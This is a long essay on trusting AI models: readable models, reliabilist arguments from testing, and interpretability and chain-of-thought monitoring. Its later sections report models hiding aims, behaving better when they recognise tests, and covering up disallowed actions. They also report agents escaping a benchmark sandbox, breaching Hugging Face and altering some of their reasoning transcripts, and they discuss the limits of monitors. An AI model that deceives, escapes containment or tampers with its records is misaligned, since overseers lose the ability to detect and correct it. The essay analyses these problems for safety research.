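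Rudin's group chose this example, but wider comparisons mostly agree with it. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers and 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though their lead shrank over time. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with five black-box models on 20 datasets and found the additive models competitive.

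Readable models sometimes perform worse than black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box had a ranking score of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an additive model outranked XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, on a collection of regression datasets, but still describes a gap between readable models and black boxes. The claim that there is no trade-off is therefore too strong as a general rule, even for tables of data. The loss in performance is usually small, but people have to measure it for each task.

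Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only when an equally accurate readable model exists, so a company could still sell the model that scored 0.917. Her weaker proposal would require companies only to report how well readable models do on the same task, so that buyers could judge whether the black box's extra accuracy was worth it.

Simple models may also hold up better under distribution shift, which would make them more reliable whether or not anyone read them. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model with pair terms that ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on 300 datasets. On 40 regression datasets, they removed a block of cases from the training data and tested on that block. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method, a difference that would rarely arise by chance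 (p = 0.006). But they tested only unfamiliar inputs. They did not test shortcuts that stop working, such as the hospital token in the X-rays, and a readable model could use those too.

### Images and language

Rudin limits the claim about accuracy mainly to noisy problems with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests. She says complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks because these tasks have little noise. For example, a picture of a chair always contains a chair. This explanation is doubtful for chatbots, since several different words could usually come next in a sentence. The other condition of the Rashomon argument seems to better explain why complex networks dominate language tasks, because nobody knows of a short list of rules that comes close to doing what a large language model does.

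For images, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to choose a species, so the comparisons shown to the user are part of the real calculation. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But a neural network still computes how similar two parts are, and the user cannot read that step. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make language models interpretable by constraining them during training.

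Rudin and colleagues now say that readable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions. They make exceptions for cases where a model is always right, where nobody needs a reason, or where a readable model isn't practical to build. Today's chatbots fall under the last exception, so this position gives little guidance on how to judge them.

### How readable the readable models are

Lipton's point that a model's size matters more than its type also applies to linear models and decision trees. He adds that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a neural network's accuracy, and people may not understand those inputs. Even a clear weight can be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

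Rudin largely accepts the point about size. She says no single definition of interpretability fits every field, and the models she has in mind are small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. CORELS and RiskSLIM both penalise size directly. She adds that some large models can give each person a short and accurate reason. A bank might have hundreds of grounds for refusal, each sufficient on its own, and could show an applicant the one that applied to her. That would help the applicant, but an auditor would still have to read all the grounds.

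But the models in the accuracy comparisons do not always fit on a card. Dimitriadis and colleagues' model has a term for every pair of inputs, which would mean 253 pair charts for the 23 inputs in the FICO data. Koike (2026) says in *BAM* that the pair charts in leading additive models are often so irregular that people cannot meaningfully check them against what they know. He replaced them with simple bell-shaped surfaces and came close to the same accuracy on six datasets. This supports Rudin's view that simpler models often lose little accuracy, but it also means that an additive model is not necessarily readable.

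### What reading a model can miss

The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for people who read models. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for fitting additive models gave different insights from the same data. A doctor who reads one model and finds it sensible may have seen only one of many equally accurate descriptions of her patients.

Rudin considers this an advantage, because an expert can choose the model that agrees with what she knows. Software can now list the options. One program displays the 1,365 best small decision trees for a set of COMPAS data, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster method that finds almost all the good trees. Two models with the same test score may treat asthmatic patients differently, and a doctor can pick the safer one. But if she searches until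 she finds a model she likes, the fact that it looks sensible is no longer independent evidence that it is right. The result depends on whether her beliefs are correct.

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, makes the more basic objection that reading a model gives "clarity, not a guarantee". A bank can see that its model does not use race, but a harmless-looking input such as a postcode may carry the same information. Reading the model shows how it uses the postcode, but the bank has to compare outcomes across groups to find out whether the result is fair.

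Rudin claims, in the 2024 paper with her colleagues, that "understandable models have understandable flaws", which people can find and fix. She does not present this as a guarantee. She bases the claim partly on her work predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could comment on the readable models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and discover false assumptions. Rudin reports that this improved accuracy significantly, while switching algorithms on a fixed dataset changed it by at most 1%. She gives no figure for the improvement, and the team still had to measure the accuracy of its predictions to know that reading the models had helped.

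## The argument for relying on tests and track record instead

Several philosophers argue that a model's measured accuracy and its record in use are better grounds for trust than an explanation. They often point to medicine, where doctors rely on treatments without fully knowing how they work.

### The comparison with drugs

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody worked out how it relieves pain until 1971. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that people could deal with not understanding AI models the way doctors deal with not understanding drugs. Ratti and Zuchowski set out the comparison in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*. Doctors often know that a treatment is associated with a benefit, but have little theory to explain it and no clear account of the mechanism. A neural network also finds associations in data without a theory of the disease, and nobody can follow how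 it uses them. Randomised trials can still show that a drug helps, so they might do the same for a model.

A randomized trial can test whether a treatment works without explaining how, because chance decides who receives it. The groups should then be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to record, so a clear difference in outcomes is evidence that the treatment caused it. In the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women to two groups. Two people read the scans in one group, and a person and an AI system read them in the other. An early analysis found similar rates of cancer detection in both groups and significantly less work for the staff in the AI group.

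A trial like this is stronger evidence than a held-out test score because it can measure what happens to patients when people use the model, not just how the model's outputs compare with recorded answers. But a trial of the pneumonia model would have had to put asthmatic patients in danger to show how they fared at home, whereas the asthma rule revealed the problem before anyone was hurt.

Ratti and Zuchowski support the comparison but think it proves less than it seems to. Ignorance of a mechanism does not imply that trials will work. Medical researchers learned from experience that trials work for drugs, and people would have to learn the same about models. Besides showing whether a drug works, trials show which dose helps which patients, on what schedule and with what outcome, so a doctor can judge whether the drug suits her patient. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to keep a similar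 record for each model, covering its data, users, equipment and purpose, and how they measured its performance. A hospital could then compare its own conditions with those in the record.

Making this comparison is probably harder for a model than for a drug. Doctors know many of the differences between patients that can change a drug's effect, such as age or kidney disease, but few people would have guessed that an X-ray network depended on a metal token. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a model that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. If those symptoms become less common as the virus mutates, the model will get worse. A hospital that knows which symptoms the model uses can anticipate this, but otherwise it may not find out until the model makes errors.

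### Computational reliabilism

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) develops computational reliabilism, a general theory of why people can trust algorithms they do not understand. He first worked it out for computer simulations, partly with Nico Formanek. It builds on process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. For example, people can know by sight that a door is closed without knowing how vision works.

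*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) applies an example about two bird-watchers to machine learning. A novice and an expert both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though she could not describe how her brain recognised the bird. A network that has processed millions of bird photographs is like the expert, at least for photographs similar to those it learned from. Its users can have good reason to believe its answer without following the computation.

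Durán contrasts two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. Under the transparency definition, someone must have shown, directly or indirectly, the steps that led to the output, and the person must have reason to believe that those were the steps. This justification is internal to the algorithm. Under computational reliabilism, the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. This requires people to have designed, coded and maintained the system in line with a range of "reliability indicators", which are external to the algorithm. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gave an earlier version of this definition that referred to a reliable "algorithm" rather than a "system", a term that also covers the people and institutions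 around the algorithm.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) imagine a hospital program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. On the transparency view, an oncologist needs to know how dose-AI arrived at 50 milligrams for a particular patient, whereas on the reliabilist view it is enough that dose-AI is reliable.

By reliability, Durán means a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, whenever they occur. A good track record is only evidence of this propensity, and the oncologist cares about the next patient, who may differ from the previous ones. If dose-AI is reliable, the definition gives her justification even if nobody has checked it, but she has no way of telling that she is justified. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Durán and Formanek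 therefore also require people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, which the indicators are supposed to supply.

### The regress argument against explanations

Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second program to explain an opaque one doesn't solve the problem, because the second program needs explaining too. Suppose a hospital uses one program to identify skin cancers and another to explain the first, perhaps with a heat map of the parts of a mole that affected the result. A doctor has reason to believe the heat map only if the second program describes the first correctly. But she can't follow the second program either, so she would need a third to explain it, and so on.

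This is a serious problem for post hoc explanations, but not for readable models such as rule lists, which need no second program to explain them. Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on readable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. That is plausible for images, but much less so for the loan and arrest data, where readable models did about as well as black boxes.

Reliabilists also have a way to stop the regress. If the doctor can trust a diagnostic program because it is reliable, she can trust an explanation program for the same reason. Researchers could test the explanation program on networks whose workings they already know and count how often it describes those workings correctly. So computational reliabilism gives people a reason to reject an explanation only when nobody has shown that the method behind it is reliable.

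### The three types of indicator

Technical performance is the most familiar type of reliability indicator in Durán's theory. It includes validation, such as comparing a model's forecast of a disease with the records of similar patients, and the methods' record of success or failure. His example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. The developers had not validated the software thoroughly, the error messages were cryptic, the operators lacked training, and no backup mechanism limited the harm. An inspector could have noticed each of these problems without following the machine's computations.

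Indicators of scientific practice concern the knowledge that goes into a system. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system contained a knowledge graph, a map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán compares this system with an imaginary one that finds the same drug from patterns in data alone. He thinks researchers would have less reason to believe the second system until other evidence, such as clinical trials, supported its answer.

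The expertise behind a system may also be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Durán takes this as a sign that the system was reliable only in some places. The mismatch alone does not show whether the system or the local doctors were wrong.

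The remaining type is the social construction of reliability, which covers the debates that lead a scientific community to accept or reject an algorithm's outputs. Other scientists objected that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with poor immunity. The researchers who had proposed it largely agreed, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. Durán says the debate helped settle how much evidence people should demand and which errors they could tolerate. However, the debate was mainly about one drug, and one good suggestion is weak evidence that a system usually makes good ones.

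He also uses the pneumonia case to show why social scrutiny matters. But the doctors could comment on the asthma rule only because the researchers could read it, so the scrutiny depended on transparency.

Durán does not claim that any one indicator is enough, and he does not say how to weigh conflicting indicators. The indicators are also proxies, like explanations, so they are good evidence only if they are more common among reliable systems than among unreliable ones. For validation, researchers can check this by comparing test scores with later performance. Durán gives no such comparison for expertise or scientific debate, and an unreliable system could also have distinguished developers.

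### The network for identifying criminals

The main example in Durán's chapter is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network scored 0.954 on the same kind of ranking measure as in the X-ray study. Durán mistakenly describes this as classifying about 95% of faces correctly.

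Wu and Zhang checked whether the result came from overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training data. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. They also considered differences in lighting, angle and clothing. These checks are evidence that the network had found a real pattern in the photographs, but not that the pattern had anything to do with crime. Wu and Zhang nevertheless announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

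Durán says the researchers had no justification for believing, based on someone's face, that he was a criminal, however accurate their network was. Crime depends on laws, social conditions and psychology, and the network used no knowledge of these. The indicators of scientific practice were missing. He adds that transparency would not have helped, because it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that computed it.

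The example supports part of Durán's view, since a criminologist could reject the network just from knowing what it was supposed to do, without seeing inside it. But it is poor evidence for trusting tests over explanations, because a test misled Wu and Zhang. Durán treats their reliance on the score as reliance on the network's inner functions. Yet, as Lipton noted, calculating a score requires only the predictions and the right answers, and Durán himself lists validation and accuracy among the external indicators.

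Durán's verdict that the network was unreliable also needs more support. He defines a system as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time over an appropriate range of cases. If the network labeled most new faces correctly, it would seem to meet that standard, however strange its method. Durán doubts that the score would hold on a larger and more varied set of photographs. That is a reasonable prediction, but testing it would take more photographs. He could instead say that the outputs were not scientifically valid. Reliability would then depend on how the network reached its answers as well as on how often they were right, which would bring his theory closer to the transparency view.

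The charge of circularity is fair against someone who treats the network's functions as proof that its answer is right, but not against someone looking for a mistake. In a footnote in both versions of the chapter, Durán concedes that a supporter of post hoc explanation could argue that the network ignored what was scientifically important in the pictures, and could in principle have reasons for a claim about justification. An explanation that highlighted the background of the photographs, for example, would have given even Wu and Zhang reason to worry. If it had highlighted the curve of the mouth, they might have taken it as support for their law. A reader would have needed the criminologist's knowledge to object, so the explanation could have helped but would not have been enough.

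### Reliable over which cases?

Reliabilism has a long-standing difficulty called the generality problem. People can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and the process may be reliable under one description and unreliable under another. The X-ray network, for example, scored much higher on images pooled from two institutions than on images from either one alone. A doctor with an image from one of them could cite the pooled score or that institution's lower score, and reliabilism has no rule for which score determines whether she should believe the output.

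The same thing can happen when people group cases by the network's answer. Suppose the face network correctly labeled 95% of criminals and 95% of non-criminals, and the police used it on 10,000 people, 100 of whom were criminals. It would label 95 of the criminals and 495 of the non-criminals as criminals. Its outputs would be correct 95% of the time overall, but only 16% of the people it labeled criminals would be criminals.

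One reply is to count only cases similar to the one at hand, which helps if people know which similarities matter. For the X-ray network, the hospital mattered as well as the patient's lungs. The records that Ratti and Zuchowski propose would also help, since users could see which conditions the tests covered. But no record can list every condition, so someone has to decide which ones to include. Even a reliabilist can use an explanation here, because it can show what the model is sensitive to and therefore which cases count as similar.

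Another objection, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys argues for, is that egregious errors affect an algorithm's reliability however rarely they occur. If dose-AI is right for 9,999 patients and gives the next a fatal overdose, few hospitals would call it reliable. Durán (2025) responds to this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. People could reply by defining reliability in terms of harm as well as frequency, but then they would need evidence about failures so rare that an ordinary number of tests would probably miss them.

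### Whether the indicators can stay external

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three challenges to the theory, one of which concerns how an indicator passes justification on to a belief. For instance, it is not obvious why the developers' expertise should give an oncologist a reason to believe that a particular dose is right. Durán leaves the mechanism open but says there is nothing mysterious about it. He compares it to trust in a microscope, which people have because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can judge their reports. The comparison helps, but it also counts against him, because the laws of optics explain how a microscope works.

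Alvarado also argues that features inside a device may be essential to its reliability. BenevolentAI seems to illustrate this. Durán first presents its knowledge graph as an example of transparency, because it shows why the system preferred baricitinib to other drugs. Later he presents the same graph as an indicator of reliability, because it contains accepted biology. But someone has to look inside the system to check that the graph contains this biology and that the system uses it.

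The remaining challenge is opacity about errors. Schmidt and Blatt cite Alvarado's point that people need some information about a system's inner workings to understand where its errors might come from. A count of past errors does not provide that information. Two versions of dose-AI could each make one mistake in a thousand, one because of a typing error in a patient's record and the other because it mishandles kidney disease. A hospital opening a kidney clinic would need to know which version it had.

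### Belief and action

Smart and colleagues accept much of the reliabilist view. They say that people who use black boxes are already reliabilists in practice, and that demands for explanation may be misplaced if the only aim is to justify belief. But they argue that justifying a decision about someone's life takes more than justifying a belief. To be morally justified, the decision has to be open to challenge, and someone has to be answerable for it. Even if COMPAS scores are accurate on average, a prisoner with a high score cannot give the model information about circumstances that its inputs left out. Smart and colleagues therefore want institutions to surround a model's outputs with a "wrapper" of human procedures for challenging decisions and holding people responsible.

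Durán and Jongsma agree that reliability is not enough for action. They give the example of an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. A perfectly reliable prediction would not settle which of them is right. The prisoner may still need some explanation to know what to challenge, but that is a reason to want transparency whether or not it is evidence of reliability.

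Schmidt and Blatt extend computational reliabilism by including the person who uses the system. They discuss a rescue robot whose screen might label an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for the other. By this standard, the MASAI trial tested the right thing, since it measured how well people and AI detected cancer together.

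They also argue that the standard for reliability should rise with the stakes. Someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays may be able to rely on her memory if a mistake would cost her a small fine, but she ought to check if a mistake would be disastrous. Similarly, a success rate that is acceptable for suggesting films could be far too low for a robot that maps radiation.

Most users cannot assess such a robot themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect and the steps they have taken to prevent them. For example, the robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. Tests with solid objects would never reveal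 this limit, but a certifier who read about it would know to test for it, and the police officer operating the robot would know when to distrust the map. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism still needs some transparency, although a construction model is far less than a full account of how a network reaches each output.

### Explanation as one indicator

In their article on black boxes, Durán and Jongsma add transparency to their list of indicators and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they say that the list is open to additions and that they never meant to rank its items, and they accept a suggestion that a measure of the system's uncertainty could be another indicator. Yet they also say that their theory does not require anyone to open the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with calling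 transparency necessary. Their position would be more consistent if they treated transparency as useful evidence that people can sometimes do without.

Supporters of explanation can accept this too. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow that a good enough record can justify trust without an explanation. On the other side, Ratti and Zuchowski say that explanation tools may not provide positive evidence that a model works but can still reveal that it uses a shortcut. The two sides disagree mostly about how much weight to give an explanation, which depends on what people already know from testing. A bank with years of repayment records from similar applicants may learn little more from an explanation. A hospital about to install an X-ray model from elsewhere could learn more from hearing about the metal token than from another thousand test images from the original hospitals.

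## The argument for reading the internals and written reasoning of large models

A bank knows what its loan model is for and can test it on years of similar cases. The developer of a general-purpose language model can't test it this way, because customers will use it for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Developers also want such a model to have no hidden aims, meaning unintended goals that it pursues while appearing to cooperate. AI researchers use the term "misalignment" for a mismatch between a model's aims and its developers' intentions.

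Nobody can turn "has no hidden aims" into a finite list of tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim described the same kind of problem for a car that has to drive safely in cities. Language models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, which makes a pass weaker evidence. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares relying on a model's behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. His answers might be informative but would obviously be unreliable.

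In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models better behaved or only better at the benchmarks.

Rudin recommends using a readable model, but that isn't an option for large language models, so developers try to find out what such a model was computing, or writing in its chain of thought, when it acted.

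### Amodei's case for looking inside

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers grow a language model more than they build it. They choose the data and the training method, but the way the model works emerges during training. They therefore cannot predict all its harmful behaviour and struggle to rule any out.

The same opacity makes it hard to find out how serious the danger is. When Amodei wrote, researchers had produced deception in somewhat artificial experiments, but he knew of no solid evidence that it arose naturally. He thought looking inside a model was the most likely way to get such evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other systems have since tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know why the model acted as it did, and its behaviour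 alone may not tell them.

Researchers first hoped to read a network one neuron at a time. In image networks they found some neurons that responded to a single concept, such as a car. Most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites the activity *h* at a given moment as a sum of a few of them:

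*h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ*

Each *d* is a pattern across many neurons, called a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature. At any one time, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers, or another AI model, then examine when a feature is active and give it a label. One feature corresponded to hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is fairly good evidence that the label was right, because changing the feature changed the output in the way the researchers would expect from the label.

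Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If he is right, the researchers had found at most 3% of Sonnet's concepts.

Amodei hopes that developers will eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan, with a high probability of detecting deception, power-seeking and many other problems. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but he worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

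In a footnote, Amodei gives his best reason for treating such a scan as evidence of reliability. Training can reward a model for appearing well behaved, so its good behaviour afterwards might show only that it learned to appear that way. A scan that played no part in training would be an independent check, much like a held-out test set. Amodei therefore warns developers against training a model directly on the scan's results, which would destroy this independence. Even checking the results repeatedly during one training run, and adjusting the training each time, would gradually weaken it. A good result is therefore weaker evidence the more often the developer has already used the same scan to change the model.

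### Reading the chain of thought

Reading what a model writes is much easier than reading its internal activity. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word, so on a hard enough task it has to use its own text as working memory. If a harmful plan takes many steps, part of it is likely to appear in the text, where a person or another model can read it. Models may also write down their intentions on easier tasks, but they don't need to, so a monitor can't depend on it.

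Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring models' written reasoning as an imperfect addition to other safety methods. They call this monitoring fragile because developers could lose it without meaning to. Training that rewards only the final result may let the reasoning drift from readable English, and future designs may let models reason without words.

An incident in July 2026 gave some support to monitoring. AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate of what would have happened, so it is weaker evidence than an actual detection.

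Two outside groups, Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mainly by reading about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had altered roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were all small, but METR could not rule out having missed more skillful ones. It also had no access to the main model involved, and, judging by the reports, nobody examined that model's internal activity. Henry takes this as a reason to develop tools for reading internals, since the model itself produces its chain of thought. He admits that the existing tools are new and that, according to DeepMind's researchers, most of them struggle with long tasks like this one.

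Written reasoning may also be getting less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two comparisons don't establish how fast this is happening, but they point in the direction Korbak and colleagues feared. A harmless-looking chain of thought counts less in a model's favour when the model can do more without writing anything down.

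### How DeepMind and Anthropic narrowed their aims

Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but by December 2025 it had stopped prioritizing this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that a nearly complete account of a model still seems far out of reach, although they can't rule it out. The useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding, so they decided to work directly on practical safety problems.

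Their experience with sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 measuring how closely the autoencoders reproduced a network's activity and how few features they needed to do it. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much a slightly smaller error mattered. The researchers learned far more when they used the autoencoders on tasks with measurable results. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it generally did not.

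That result matters for transparency as a proxy because the more readable classifier was no more reliable under distribution shift. But it covers only one way of making a classifier readable, and the team still found sparse autoencoders useful for making unexpected discoveries.

Nanda and colleagues now ask researchers to choose a task that has a measurable result and where success would make them more confident about the larger goal. They also advise trying the simplest methods first, such as reading the chain of thought. Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's researchers weakened an internal signal associated with being tested and uncovered misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. Nanda (2025) noted in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that a simple adjustment of the model's activity had worked better in the audit than more complex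 methods.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better.

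Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way of doing the translation. They start with two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers:

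*activity → description → reconstructed activity*

Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions should become more informative as training goes on. The researchers measured this on three Claude models and found that they did.

However, nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being readable or faithful. Two copies of a model could in principle use an ordinary phrase as a code for something else without making the reconstruction worse. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model's internal activity represented being in a test, although the model never mentioned a test in its output.

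Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary defence. Amodei's goal for 2027, a tool that can reliably detect most problems, did not strictly require a complete account of a model, so the change of direction doesn't rule it out. But a tool that reliable would presumably work as a primary defence, and in December 2026 Anthropic's team did not think it had one.

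### Why sceptics doubt that inspection will be reliable

Nanda had lowered his expectations before his team changed course. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that no current line of research, on internals or behaviour, will produce highly reliable ways to judge the safety of AI systems far more capable than people. One problem is that interpretability tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and nobody knows what that part contains. Researchers also have no known correct explanation of a large model against which to check their own.

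The biggest difficulty is showing that something is absent. Researchers who find a pattern of activity that causes a model to deceive people have learned something definite, but if they search and find nothing, the model may be honest or the tool may have missed the pattern. In the pneumonia case, too, it was easier to find faults than to rule them out. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as seeing no "realistic world" in which researchers understand enough of a model's messiness to give robust guarantees.

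Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that trying to trace a large model's behaviour to individual parts was a mistake from the start. A model that fills a terabyte of storage may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should look for patterns at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following each molecule.

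They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of how a model called Chinchilla answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers spent months working out an explanation, which partly broke down when they changed the task slightly. An explanation that fails under a small change is poor evidence about how the model will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

Hendrycks had already left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021. In a comment on DeepMind's post, he thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He and Hiscott still favour studying representations spread across many neurons, without tracing every step of the computation. The adjustment to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was roughly this kind of work, so the developers have moved some way towards their critics. The record that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite is strong evidence against expecting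 a complete explanation of a model soon, but much weaker evidence against monitoring for one kind of activity.

### What an imperfect check can add

Nanda still supports the research, because an imperfect check can catch some of what other checks miss. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he gave the example of a tool that 90% of the time picks up 90% of the concepts a model is using. He thought such a tool would help people "muddle through" if they combined it with other techniques.

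Watching a model for longer helps with a tool's occasional misses, but not with concepts the tool can't detect. Suppose a hidden aim involves one concept, and there is a 10% chance that the tool can't detect that concept at all. If the tool can detect it, it still misses it one time in ten. The chance of missing the aim on a single occasion is therefore 19% (10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%). If the aim is active on two occasions and the tool's occasional misses are unrelated, the chance of missing it both times falls to 10.9%. It never falls below 10%, however long people watch.

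Inspection can add less to behavioural tests than its overall detection rate suggests. If 100 models had hidden aims and behavioural tests caught 60 of them, 40 would remain. An inspection tool that catches half of all hidden aims would catch 20 of those 40 if its misses were unrelated to the tests' misses. But the aims that tests miss might also be the hardest to find inside a model. If the tool caught only 4 of the 40, 36 faulty models would pass both checks.

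| Checks used | Faulty models that pass | Share of passing models that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 40 | 4.3% |
| Tests and inspection, unrelated misses | 20 | 2.2% |
| Tests and inspection, mostly the same misses | 36 | 3.8% |

The table assumes that neither check rejects a good model. Under that assumption, the reply to the sceptics is correct, but the size of the benefit depends on how often inspection finds faults that tests miss. Researchers can estimate this rate from audits of models with planted faults.

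Some researchers object to settling for partial checks. In the discussion under DeepMind's post, one complained that much of the field, including pragmatic interpretability, no longer aims to solve misalignment. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which could greatly reduce the risk even if nothing solves the problem outright. They disagree mainly about how likely a deeper theory is, and evidence about present tools can't settle that.

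### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer judging a real model must decide how far to trust this evidence. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. It claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It based the second claim on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it had trained the current ones, and an assessment of their alignment. It also argued that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

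Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

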